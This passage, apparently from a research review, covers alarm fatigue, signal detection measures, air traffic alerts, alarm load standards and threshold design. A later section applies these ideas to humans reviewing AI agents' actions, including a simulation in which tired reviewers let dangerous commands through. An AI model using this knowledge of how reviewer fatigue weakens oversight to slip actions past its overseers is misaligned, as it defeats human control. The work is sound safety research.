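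| Tiredness | Grows during a shift and affects unfamiliar signals too | Compare first hours after days off |
| Different mix of alarms | Response to each type is unchanged | Recalculate with the old mix |
| Growing skill | Affects only alarms that need no action | Check response to actionable alarms |
| Better automation | Reaches all reviewers at the same time | Have experts re-examine a sample of the work |

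Several causes can be present at once, and some of their patterns overlap, so a supervisor who finds two causes probably won't be able to tell exactly how much each contributed.

### Known-answer tests

Real emergencies are too rare to show whether an operator would still catch one, and the right response is often unclear afterward. A known-answer test avoids both problems because it can be run more often and the right response is known in advance.

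Airport X-ray screening, which projects images of weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of bags, is the established example of such testing. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, so a test adds little more than a second look.

Screeners in the four-month study spotted about 86% of the projected items. In a separate analysis of four years of data, Buser and colleagues found that the average stayed below 90% for the first two and a half years. But when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the same airport, screeners caught only 79%. The projected images are probably easier to spot, partly because some look artificial. In a study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. The score is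 useful for comparing screeners or tracking one over time, but passing 90% of planted tests doesn't mean an operator will catch 90% of real threats.

**How often to plant cases.** Airports usually project an item into 1 to 4% of bags, and the airport with four years of data aimed for 2.9%. No experiment seems to have established the best rate. Most other jobs have too few cases to accumulate tests quickly. At a rate of 3%, an operator with 100 alarms a week would get three tests a week and would need about 42 weeks to reach 125, the average number of tests at which the airport's scores had a reliability of 0.7. Raising the rate would shorten this but take up more of the operator's time.

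Testing people with planted alarms is much riskier in some jobs than in others. On a hospital ward, a planted alarm could send a nurse away from a patient who needs help. For someone reviewing an AI agent's commands, checking a planted one takes only a few seconds and is safe provided the system can never run it.

Operators may also learn to recognize the planted cases. The airport used about 1,000 images for each of two types of machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because it is hard to tell good screeners from very good ones when all their scores are close to the maximum.

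Airports add fake threats to X-ray images partly to make threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people who searched for rare items looked at fewer objects, decided sooner that nothing was there, and became less willing to report a target. Adding fake threats should counteract these effects. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, it also gives screeners regular feedback, which they almost never get from real threats, and that feedback may improve their motivation.

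These benefits complicate the measurement, because the score shows how well people perform when they expect tests, and detection might fall if the tests stopped. A screener who sees almost no threats except projected ones may also conclude that a suspicious bag is safe once the system reports no projection. Buser and colleagues therefore advise also keeping the tests that use real items.

It is less certain that planting known cases improves detection in other fields. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve sensitivity compared with screening each image twice. Known-answer tests are better supported as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it.

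### Sensitivity and response bias

Broadbent's distinction for watchkeepers also applies to screeners. Their hit rate can fall because they lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion, also called a shift in response bias. Telling these causes apart requires both the hit rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless bags that the screener stops.

Ordinary projection systems don't measure this well, because screeners stop many bags for legitimate reasons, such as an oversized bottle of liquid. Some systems instead show stored images of whole bags, including bags known to be harmless, so they can measure both rates.

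Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the usual measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate).

The function *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A *d*′ of 0 means that the screener can't tell the two kinds of bag apart. The standard measure of bias uses the same two numbers:

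*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-positive rate)].

A positive *c* means that the screener is reluctant to stop a bag, and a negative one that the screener stops bags readily.

Suppose an airport shows a screener 200 bags that each contain a weapon and 200 harmless ones. At first the screener stops 180 of the bags with weapons and 20 of the harmless ones. The table compares this baseline with three possible results from a later test.

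| | Weapons spotted | Harmless bags stopped | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 2.56 | 0 |
| More reluctant to stop a bag | 150 (75%) | 6 (3%) | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Worse at telling bags apart | 150 (75%) | 50 (25%) | 1.35 | 0 |
| Skips half of the bags | 90 (45%) | 10 (5%) | 1.52 | 0.89 |

The screener misses the same number of weapons in the second and third rows, so a supervisor who saw only the hit rate would treat the two results alike. But the reluctant screener can still tell harmless bags from those with weapons, and now needs stronger evidence before stopping one. That would fit distrust, a long period without real threats, or pressure to keep the line moving. The other screener stops more harmless bags and misses more weapons than in the first row, which suggests tiredness, poor eyesight, lost skill or inattention. Encouraging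 this screener to stop more bags would catch some of the weapons but lead to even more unnecessary searches.

The last row describes a screener who passes half of the bags without looking at them and inspects the rest as well as before. Sensitivity and bias both appear to have changed, although the screener's ability has not. A reviewer who approves some of an AI agent's requests without reading them would produce the same pattern. The two measures therefore narrow down the cause but do not identify it. A record of which cases the operator opened would help to distinguish skipping from poor judgment.

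The usual formula also assumes that dangerous and harmless bags vary equally in how suspicious they look. Sterchi and colleagues tested this by asking 31 professional screeners to inspect the same kind of images normally and then with a greater readiness to stop bags. A valid measure of sensitivity should have stayed the same, but *d*′ fell. Weapons probably vary more than harmless bags because some are easy to see and others are hidden or turned edge-on. A second experiment with 124 screeners supported an alternative measure that allows for this:

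*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(hit rate) − *s* × *z*(false-positive rate)],

where *s* is the spread of harmless bags divided by the spread of dangerous ones. The researchers estimated *s* at 0.5 and recommend always calculating this measure along with *d*′.

Using *s* = 0.5 changes the diagnosis in the example. The reluctant screener's sensitivity falls from 2.43 to 2.04, while that of the screener who is worse at telling bags apart falls to 1.28. If only the reluctant screener's bias had shifted, reducing false positives to 3%, the hit rate would have been about 84%. It fell to 75%, which suggests some loss of sensitivity too. The value of 0.5 comes from X-ray images of bags, and other tasks would need their own estimate.

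Both measures also need many tests. With 20 bags of each kind instead of 200, even the fall in *d*′ from 2.56 to 1.35 would not be statistically significant.

### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft are about to come closer together than the rules allow. Many of these alerts are false, and investigators have partly blamed some collisions on a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for this effect in records of 495 alerts from American en route centers, which direct aircraft between airports. They used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true, and whether and when the controller changed an aircraft's course or altitude.

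Of the alerts, 45% were false, with a range of 28 to 58%. Centers with more false alerts also had more unanswered alerts, but there was no evidence that their controllers ignored more of the true alerts or answered them later. The additional unanswered alerts seem to have been false ones, which needed no response. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a companion paper with slightly different counts, reports that centers with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

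Controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they had already seen the conflict developing on their own displays. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the false alerts did not cause cry-wolf behavior and that the alert's algorithm needed no major change.

This is good evidence that experienced operators can live with a high rate of false alarms, but three features of the study limit how much it shows. First, the alerts were not very unreliable by laboratory standards. Even where 58% were false, the predictive value was 0.42, and participants in the experiment by Getty and colleagues still mostly responded immediately when the predictive value was 0.39. A strong cry-wolf effect would therefore have been surprising at any of these centers.

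The analysis also compared centers with one another at a single time. If years of false alerts had made controllers at every center a little slower, the comparison would not have shown it. When a controller acts before an alert, the response time is weak evidence of how that controller would react to an unexpected alert.

Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two conflicting aircraft were hard to visualize, controllers were less likely to act before an alert (they relied on the system more) and less likely to act when it came (they complied with it less). This suggests that controllers do so well in ordinary cases because of what they can see for themselves, though it does not prove a cry-wolf effect. The researchers suggested adapting the alert system to these harder conflicts.

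Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) reached a more worried conclusion from similar evidence in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*. The Federal Aviation Administration requested the study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers examined radar data and voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings at 22 facilities. In en route centers, controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts or 91% of the low-altitude warnings. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

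No error followed any of the alerts without a response, but there were only a few hundred of them, so an error rate of just over half a percent could easily have gone unnoticed. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information, and warned that so many could desensitize them. Their estimate is much higher than the 45% that Wickens's team found because it includes alerts that were correct but unnecessary.

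A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), estimates that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centers were nuisance alerts, the same as the share that received no response. Treating a missing response as a sign that an alert was unnecessary can hide desensitization. If a controller began to ignore important alerts, those alerts would be counted as unnecessary, and the alert system would look worse instead.

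Controllers might resist the cry-wolf effect that appears so readily in students because they watch the traffic continuously and can judge an alert within seconds, while many laboratory participants had only the alarm to go on. Controllers also have years of training, and ignoring a conflict could kill hundreds of people, whereas a student would lose a few points. In the laboratory, people who could check an alarm rarely ignored it altogether, so access to independent information may matter more than professional status.

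If so, the finding applies to some operators much better than to others. A nurse in a different room can't see the patient, and a programmer may not be able to tell what a command will do by reading it. Controllers may also be less protected where alerts are less reliable or harder to tell apart. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, warns that frequent false conflict alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms with the same sound.

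### Security warnings over days and weeks

The most direct test for habituation is to vary an alarm's appearance while keeping everything else the same. Vance, Anderson and their colleagues did this with computer security warnings in two experiments.

In the five-day experiment, participants lay in a brain scanner while the eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw 260 images a day for three seconds each, and rated how serious each warning was. Twenty of the warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another 20 also appeared four times a day, but with a symbol, a red background, a jiggling motion or a zoom effect, so no version appeared twice in one day. The other images showed ordinary software, and 20 of these were new each day. These new images were a check on tiredness, which should have reduced the response to them as well.

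Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell as a warning was repeated within a day, and activity in another region, the insula, fell from day to day. Eye tracking shows the size of the effect more clearly. People's eyes settled on a warning about 0.25 fewer times with each repetition, or 0.76 fewer times by the fourth viewing. They regained 0.37 overnight, so about half of each day's loss remained the next morning, which roughly accounts for the fall in the daily average over the week.

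It is less clear whether recovery weakens over time. Vance and colleagues report that it shrank during the week in the eye-tracking data, but the statistical evidence is weak, and neither the brain scans nor the second experiment confirmed it. Varying a warning's appearance slowed the within-day decline in eye movements by about a third. It also slowed the decline across days but did not improve overnight recovery.

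In the three-week experiment with phone apps, 55 students saw a permission warning that always looked the same. For the other 47, its appearance changed each time, with a new set of four designs every four days. Both groups refused 87% of the dangerous apps at the start. By the end, students who saw the unchanging warning refused 55%, and those who saw the changing one refused 76%.

The 21-point difference is strong evidence of habituation, because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, and boredom and learned distrust should have affected both groups about equally. Boredom and distrust may well explain some of the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed, but so could habituation to those warnings.

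A survey at the end also suggests that students had not decided the permissions were harmless. On average, they rated their concern about the dangerous ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones, yet many had installed the apps anyway. They may have stopped reading the warnings or stopped believing that this app store's warnings meant anything.

Rest helped here as well. The odds of refusing a dangerous app were about twice as high when a student had gone at least a day without a warning, though the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be close to zero. Any recovery was too small to stop the decline.

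The analysis left out 32 of the 134 students, who dropped out within the first week. If they were the least careful, the real decline may be steeper than the reported one. The experiment was also too short to show whether changing warnings keep their advantage. Students still refused fewer dangerous apps at the end than at the beginning, and even a warning that keeps changing could become familiar after six months.

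## Setting alarm thresholds with the operator's response in mind

If operators respond less because an alarm is often false, making it false less often can restore their response. Designers can do this with a better sensor or by raising the alarm threshold, the level of evidence at which the system sounds an alarm. For example, a monitor that sounds when blood oxygen falls below 85% instead of 90% gives fewer alarms, but it misses some real problems and reports others later. A designer who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm will set the threshold low. This makes sense if operators answer every alarm, but much less sense if the extra false alarms cause them to answer fewer.

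### From hit rate to predictive value

An alarm's positive predictive value depends on its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate. The hit rate *H* is the share of events that set off the alarm. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of event-free cases that set it off, and the base rate *b* is the share of cases that contain an event.

Out of *N* cases, *bN* contain an event, and the alarm sounds for *bNH* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* cases contain no event, and the alarm sounds for (1 − *b*)*NF* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives

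predictive value = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that 5% of harmless items trigger an alarm, not that 5% of alarms are false. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) gives an invented example of an air cargo scanner that examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives. The scanner sounds an alarm for 90 of these 100 and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developers' test report would show a good hit rate of 90% and a good false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 15% of the 590 alarms that operators see are true.

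The predictive value is so low because explosives are rare. If half of the items contained explosives, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be true. Laboratory tests can easily mislead because events are usually far more common in them than at work.

### One detector at two thresholds

In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 100,000 cases and an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000, so there are 100 events.

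| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 76% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| True alarms | 95 | 76 |
| Missed events | 5 | 24 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Predictive value | 1.9% | 13% |

The detector distinguishes events from non-events equally well at both settings (*d*′ is about 3.3), so only the threshold differs. If we consider only the detector, the low threshold is safer because it misses 5 events instead of 24.

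Suppose that operators can't tell which alarms are true and match probabilities, answering the same percentage of alarms as are true. At the low threshold, they answer 1.9% of the alarms and catch about 2 of the 100 events. At the high threshold, they answer 13% and catch about 10. Operators would therefore catch more than five times as many events at the high threshold, even though the detector misses almost five times as many there.

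This result depends on how operators respond. If they answer a share *r* of true alarms, they catch a share *H* × *r* of all events. The table shows how many of the 100 events they would catch under different assumptions, if they can't tell true alarms from false ones before answering.

| How operators respond | Caught at the low threshold | Caught at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alarms as often as they are true | 2 | 10 |
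| Answer half of the alarms at either threshold | 48 | 38 |
| Answer 60% at the low threshold and 90% at the high one | 57 | 68 |
| Answer 80% at the low threshold and all at the high one | 76 | 76 |
| Answer every alarm | 95 | 76 |
| Have time to answer only 1,000 alarms | 19 | 76 |

The low threshold is better as long as operators' response rate to its alarms is at least 80% of their rate at the high threshold (76/95 = 0.8). Strict probability matching probably underestimates how often operators would respond at a predictive value of 1.9%. The lowest predictive value Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, and students who could check an alarm at that level usually did. In Roden's study, people whose security alerts were 96% false still caught nearly all the attacks, though sorting alerts was their task, not an interruption to other work.

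The last row of the table may be more realistic for a busy operator. It assumes a limit on how many alarms a person can answer, but no distrust of the alarms. An operator who can answer 1,000 alarms would get to about a fifth of them at the low threshold and all of them, with time to spare, at the high threshold.

If operators did match probabilities, no threshold for this detector would let them catch more than about 27% of events, under the normal curves that the *d*′ formula assumes. To catch more, they would need a better detector or a way to tell which alarms were true.

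Lowering the threshold in this example adds about 4,500 alarms, of which only 19 (0.4%) are true, compared with 1.9% of all alarms at the low threshold. Even if operators answered every alarm, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if a missed event were more than about 237 times as harmful as an unnecessary response. A designer who looked only at the 1.9% average would put the break-even point at about 53 times and could set the threshold too low.

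Operators can also reduce an alarm's effective hit rate to zero by switching it off. Cazares cites a newspaper report that air traffic controllers at Los Angeles International Airport turned off the sound on a radar system in 2006 because of a false alarm. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet. The incident doesn't prove that the sound would have helped, but designers who assume the alarm is on will miscalculate wherever people commonly disable it.

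Testing the detector and its operators together would be a better way to choose a threshold. An organization could try each setting for several weeks and use known-answer tests, where these are safe, to compare how many events the operators catch. A short trial would probably favor the low threshold, because operators would still be answering alarms that they would later learn to ignore.

Adding a second detector can sometimes reduce false alarms with fewer added misses than raising the threshold would cause. In Cazares's example, the 590 items that set off the first scanner go to a more expensive one. About 15% of these items contain explosives, compared with 1% of the original cargo. With a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, the second scanner sounds for 88 of the 90 remaining threats and 20 of the 500 harmless items, so 81% of the final alarms are true. Together, the scanners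 miss 12 threats instead of 10 but remove 480 of the 500 false alarms. The calculation assumes that they don't make the same mistakes. If both mistook the same kind of dense object for explosives, the second would repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

### How reliable an aid has to be

*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), a review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, examines how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. The review defines reliability as the share of all cases, with or without an event, that the aid classifies correctly. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon reached their answer.

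The review covered 16 studies in which people could see all the raw data and knew from training or instructions that the aid could be wrong. These studies provided 35 comparisons of performance with and without an aid. A comparison scored +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few scored 2 or −2 where studies tested several levels of reliability. A straight line through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%. Wickens and Colcombe, in their study of a cockpit traffic display, cite the same review for a figure of around 75%.

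An unreliable aid should do little harm if people ignore it, but Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on one after it has become so unreliable that they would do better without it.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison without the aid, added three others, and measured how much each aid helped or harmed, not just whether the effect was significant. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the crossover point was 65%, which seems close to the original estimate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in how much an aid helped.

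The evidence for the crossover point is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have found a crossover point. A cutoff of 70 to 75% is therefore a rough summary of a few laboratory tasks rather than a property of human operators.

An aid's predictive value did not reliably indicate whether it would help. In one visual search experiment, only 23% of the aid's alarms were true, but the aid substantially improved performance. The review therefore gives designers no minimum predictive value to aim for. The studies were few and differed in many other ways, so the lack of a clear relationship doesn't show that false alarms are harmless.

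The reliability cutoff is also almost useless for rare events. In the worked example, the detector classifies 95.0% of cases correctly at the low threshold and 99.5% at the high one, so both settings pass easily. A detector that never sounded would also pass, because it would classify 99.9% of cases correctly.

Rein and colleagues assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software passed the 65% mark when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no warning, including pairs that were far apart. It failed when they gave no credit for these pairs. They concluded that controllers would have to help decide which pairs were close enough to count.

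Later experiments support the general idea that more reliable aids help more, but they also show that people make poor use of good ones. Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids that were 85 or 96% reliable helped people tell signals from noise. McCarley (2020) tested an aid with a *d*′ of 3, not far below that of the detector in the worked example. The results of people who used it were close to those of the least efficient ways of combining a person's judgment with the aid's. If people often disregard good advice, the reliability at which an aid begins to help will depend on the person and the task as well as the aid.

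### Four false alarms for every miss

Two aids can be equally reliable but make different kinds of error. Wickens and Colcombe tested the effect of the alert threshold with student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a rectangle while watching a small traffic display. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were on course to come within three miles. An alert flagged these conflicts with about 75% reliability.

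In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, the alert gave as many false alarms as misses. In the second, with 12 other pilots, a lower threshold produced four false alarms for every miss.

| | One false alarm per miss | Four false alarms per miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (*d*′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Average tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots with the lower threshold did better on both tasks. They seem to have worried less about missed conflicts and looked at the traffic display less, which left more attention for tracking. But they showed a mild cry-wolf effect, responding about a second later in some conditions. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have good reason to accept more false alarms than misses.

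The improvement in sensitivity is surprisingly large given that the alert itself was only slightly better in the second experiment, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain it. Slower responses may have helped, because a conflict is easier to judge as the aircraft get closer. Differences between the pilots could also have contributed, because the two groups took part in separate experiments and were not randomly assigned to the thresholds.

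This result doesn't justify setting a 4:1 ratio of false alarms to misses everywhere. Conflicts were so common that 70% of the alerts were still true at the lower threshold, and Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger where fewer than half are true. A 4:1 ratio is also much stricter when events are rare. In the worked example, the low threshold produces 999 false alarms per miss and the high one about 21, and reaching 4:1 would require a threshold so high that the detector missed about 37 of the 100 events.

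An earlier experiment from the same research group found the opposite pattern when pilots were busy. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Some had no failure alert, some had a perfect one, and the others had a 60% reliable alert prone to either false alarms or misses. Each failure lasted 30 seconds. The table shows the results for failures during target inspection.

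| Alert | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s |
| 60% reliable, prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s |
| 60% reliable, prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s |

Both unreliable alert systems were worse than none, and the one prone to false alarms was the worst, partly because pilots were slower to check its alerts. Eye tracking showed that they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert from that system, compared with 4 seconds when the system was prone to misses. They then spent several more seconds confirming that the failure was real.

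When the pilots were not inspecting a target, they all detected every failure, and even the unreliable alerts more than halved their response time. A threshold that works well in a quiet test can therefore fail when the operator is busy. Each pilot faced only ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between the two kinds of alert were statistically significant.

Perceived stakes also affect how people respond to a threshold. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students search blurred images for the digit 3 with an aid that was prone to false alarms, prone to misses, or neither. Students gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and they could give up two points to look again before deciding. Half believed the task was modeled on cancer screening, and the rest thought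 they were sorting two types of tissue.

Students using the aid prone to false alarms rechecked more often than any other group when the task was described as being about cancer, and less often than any other group when it was described as sorting tissue. The description made little difference with the other two aids. A low threshold may therefore lead people to check carefully when they take the danger seriously and carelessly when they don't. Testing a hospital alarm on students who think they are sorting images could lead to wrong conclusions about how nurses would respond to it.

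### Limits on alarm load

Guidance for refineries and chemical plants limits how many alarms an operator should receive, true or false. One source of concern was the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists it as a key incident in *Why is alarm management an issue?* According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms came faster than operators could respond, and the system marked most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only informative. Operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

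The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, appeared in 2024. The limits below are from the 1999 edition, as reported by Reising and Montgomery in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005). They added the two "possibly" labels because the guide had none for those ranges.

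| Alarms in 10 minutes | During normal operation, on average | In the first 10 minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
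| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive; operators very likely to abandon the system |

The American standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), covers all alarms that reach an operator through the control system. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the standard's targets as one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. Even fewer than ten alarms after an upset can be difficult to handle if several need a complex response.

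According to Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, the targets in these documents rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees that wrote them. Chemical Engineering, which also published the article, adds that more research on operators' performance is needed to validate the targets. An HSE survey that preceded the EEMUA guide found that operators received an average of about five alarms per ten minutes, but it did not show how many they could handle.

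Support for the upset limit came later. Reising and Montgomery describe an analysis of videos of operators handling upsets in a realistic simulator, which estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Research on mental workload suggested keeping people occupied for no more than 80% of the time, which allows one alarm about every 61 seconds (49/0.8), or roughly ten in ten minutes. This calculation doesn't justify the much lower limit for normal operation, because one alarm every ten minutes would occupy an operator for only about 8% of the time. That limit may be reasonable only because the operator has other work to do.

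Plants meet the limit for normal operation much more easily than the one for upsets. Reising and Montgomery collected alarm records from 37 operator consoles, mostly in North America, and found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes. About a third of the consoles stayed below one, and another quarter were between one and two. None kept every ten-minute period below ten alarms, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The industry as a whole probably does worse, because companies had data more readily available for their better consoles. *Case study of alarms rates in two pipeline companies* (2010) also found a mismatch between the standards and operators' actual workloads.

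In an experiment for Uhack's 2010 thesis, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, 39 people operated a simulated liquid pipeline. According to Chemical Processing, they were students, and the experiment tested 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Response times were about the same at the four lower rates and significantly longer at 20. A paper with the same title as the thesis recommends no more than one alarm per minute.

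Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response time differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing, operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest.

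These times explain why operators could not keep up at the highest rate. At 15 alarms per ten minutes, an operator has 40 seconds for each and needs 19. At 30, the operator has 20 seconds and needs nearly 26, so about seven alarms are left over every ten minutes. If this continued for an hour, about 40 would be waiting. Operators protected the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones, so an average response time would have obscured how much of the neglect fell on low-priority alarms.

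Experience helped mainly at high alarm rates. When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, the two groups performed about equally at 10 alarms per 10 minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. Chemical Processing calls the published limits conservative but notes that the experiments left out most of an operator's other work. An operator who is also controlling the process and talking to colleagues would presumably become overloaded at a lower alarm rate.

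These experiments measured overload rather than desensitization, because nobody spent weeks with the same alarms or gradually learned that most were useless. One alarm every ten minutes is 72 in a 12-hour shift. If only one of the 72 needs action, the operator has plenty of time to answer them all but good reason to stop trying. The app experiment by Vance and colleagues found a decline with about five warnings a day. A plant can therefore meet the limits on alarm load and still desensitize its operators.

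Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them less successful than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. This is a reason to examine which alarms a higher threshold would remove, not only how many.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

People who supervise AI agents face the same choice of threshold. A program called a guard can give each proposed action a risk score and send those that score above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees more actions when the threshold is lower. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) simulated what would happen if each additional request made the reviewer less reliable.

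The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An AI model scored the risk of the less obvious ones. The penalty for letting an action through without review was 50 if it should have been blocked and 5 if it needed approval. The penalty for sending a safe action to the reviewer was 1. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send almost everything for review.

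Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability depends on the number of requests so far, ℓ:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the chance is 80% at the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onward.

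A dangerous action can get through if the guard allows it without asking, or if the guard asks a reviewer who is no longer paying enough attention. Raising the threshold makes the first failure more common, and lowering it makes the second more common. Each unnecessary request also makes the reviewer less reliable on later requests, until reliability reaches its minimum.

| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard sends everything |
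|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, the safest policy sent 64 to 72% of the actions for review rather than all of them. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and states that the result follows from this assumption. If the reviewer's reliability stayed at 100%, sending everything would be safest by definition. The simulation shows how more review could reduce safety, but it isn't evidence that more review does so in practice.

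The little evidence there is about reviewers also suggests that the curve is too optimistic about fresh ones, as Turan acknowledges. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, refusals became rarer later in a session, as the curve would predict, but even fresh reviewers let most of the dangerous commands through. The model also leaves out breaks and doesn't distinguish a tedious hour from a busy minute with the same number of requests. Tiredness, overload and desensitization would all look the same in it, although they call for different thresholds. If the problem were overload, for instance, spreading the same requests over more time could solve it without raising the threshold.

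The 64 to 72% range would be a poor target for a real guard, mainly because 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, were dangerous by Turan's definition. If only 1% of an agent's actions were dangerous, a guard that sent 64% of all actions for review would give the reviewer more than 60 requests for each dangerous one. The best share to send would probably be much lower, though it would also depend on how well the guard could distinguish dangerous actions from the rest.

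Reviewers may disagree even about which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). One considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and another only 45. A guard's hit rate and false-alarm rate would therefore depend on who labeled the actions.

An experiment with people could replace the assumed curve with a measured one. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers different numbers of requests and plant dangerous requests at random points. Giving some reviewers the same number of requests over a longer period would also show whether their reliability depended on the total or the pace.

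## What restores response

The remedy for a slow response has to fit its cause. A better alarm threshold can restore an operator's response, but it won't help someone who is slow because of a fourth night shift.

| Remedy | Should help with | Should do little for |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring uninformative and repeated alarms | Learned distrust, habituation, overload | Tiredness |
| Graded alarms, which show how likely the condition is | Learned distrust | Tiredness |
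| Changing how an alarm looks or sounds | Habituation | Learned distrust |
| Breaks and shorter shifts | Tiredness, loss of vigilance | Learned distrust |
| More staff, or the same work spread over more time | Overload | Learned distrust |

Retiring useless alarms addresses the most causes of desensitization, so it is usually the sensible place to start. However, the evidence that it restores response is weaker than its popularity suggests, because most trials counted alarms without measuring how operators responded to the remaining ones.

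### Retiring alarms that tell people nothing

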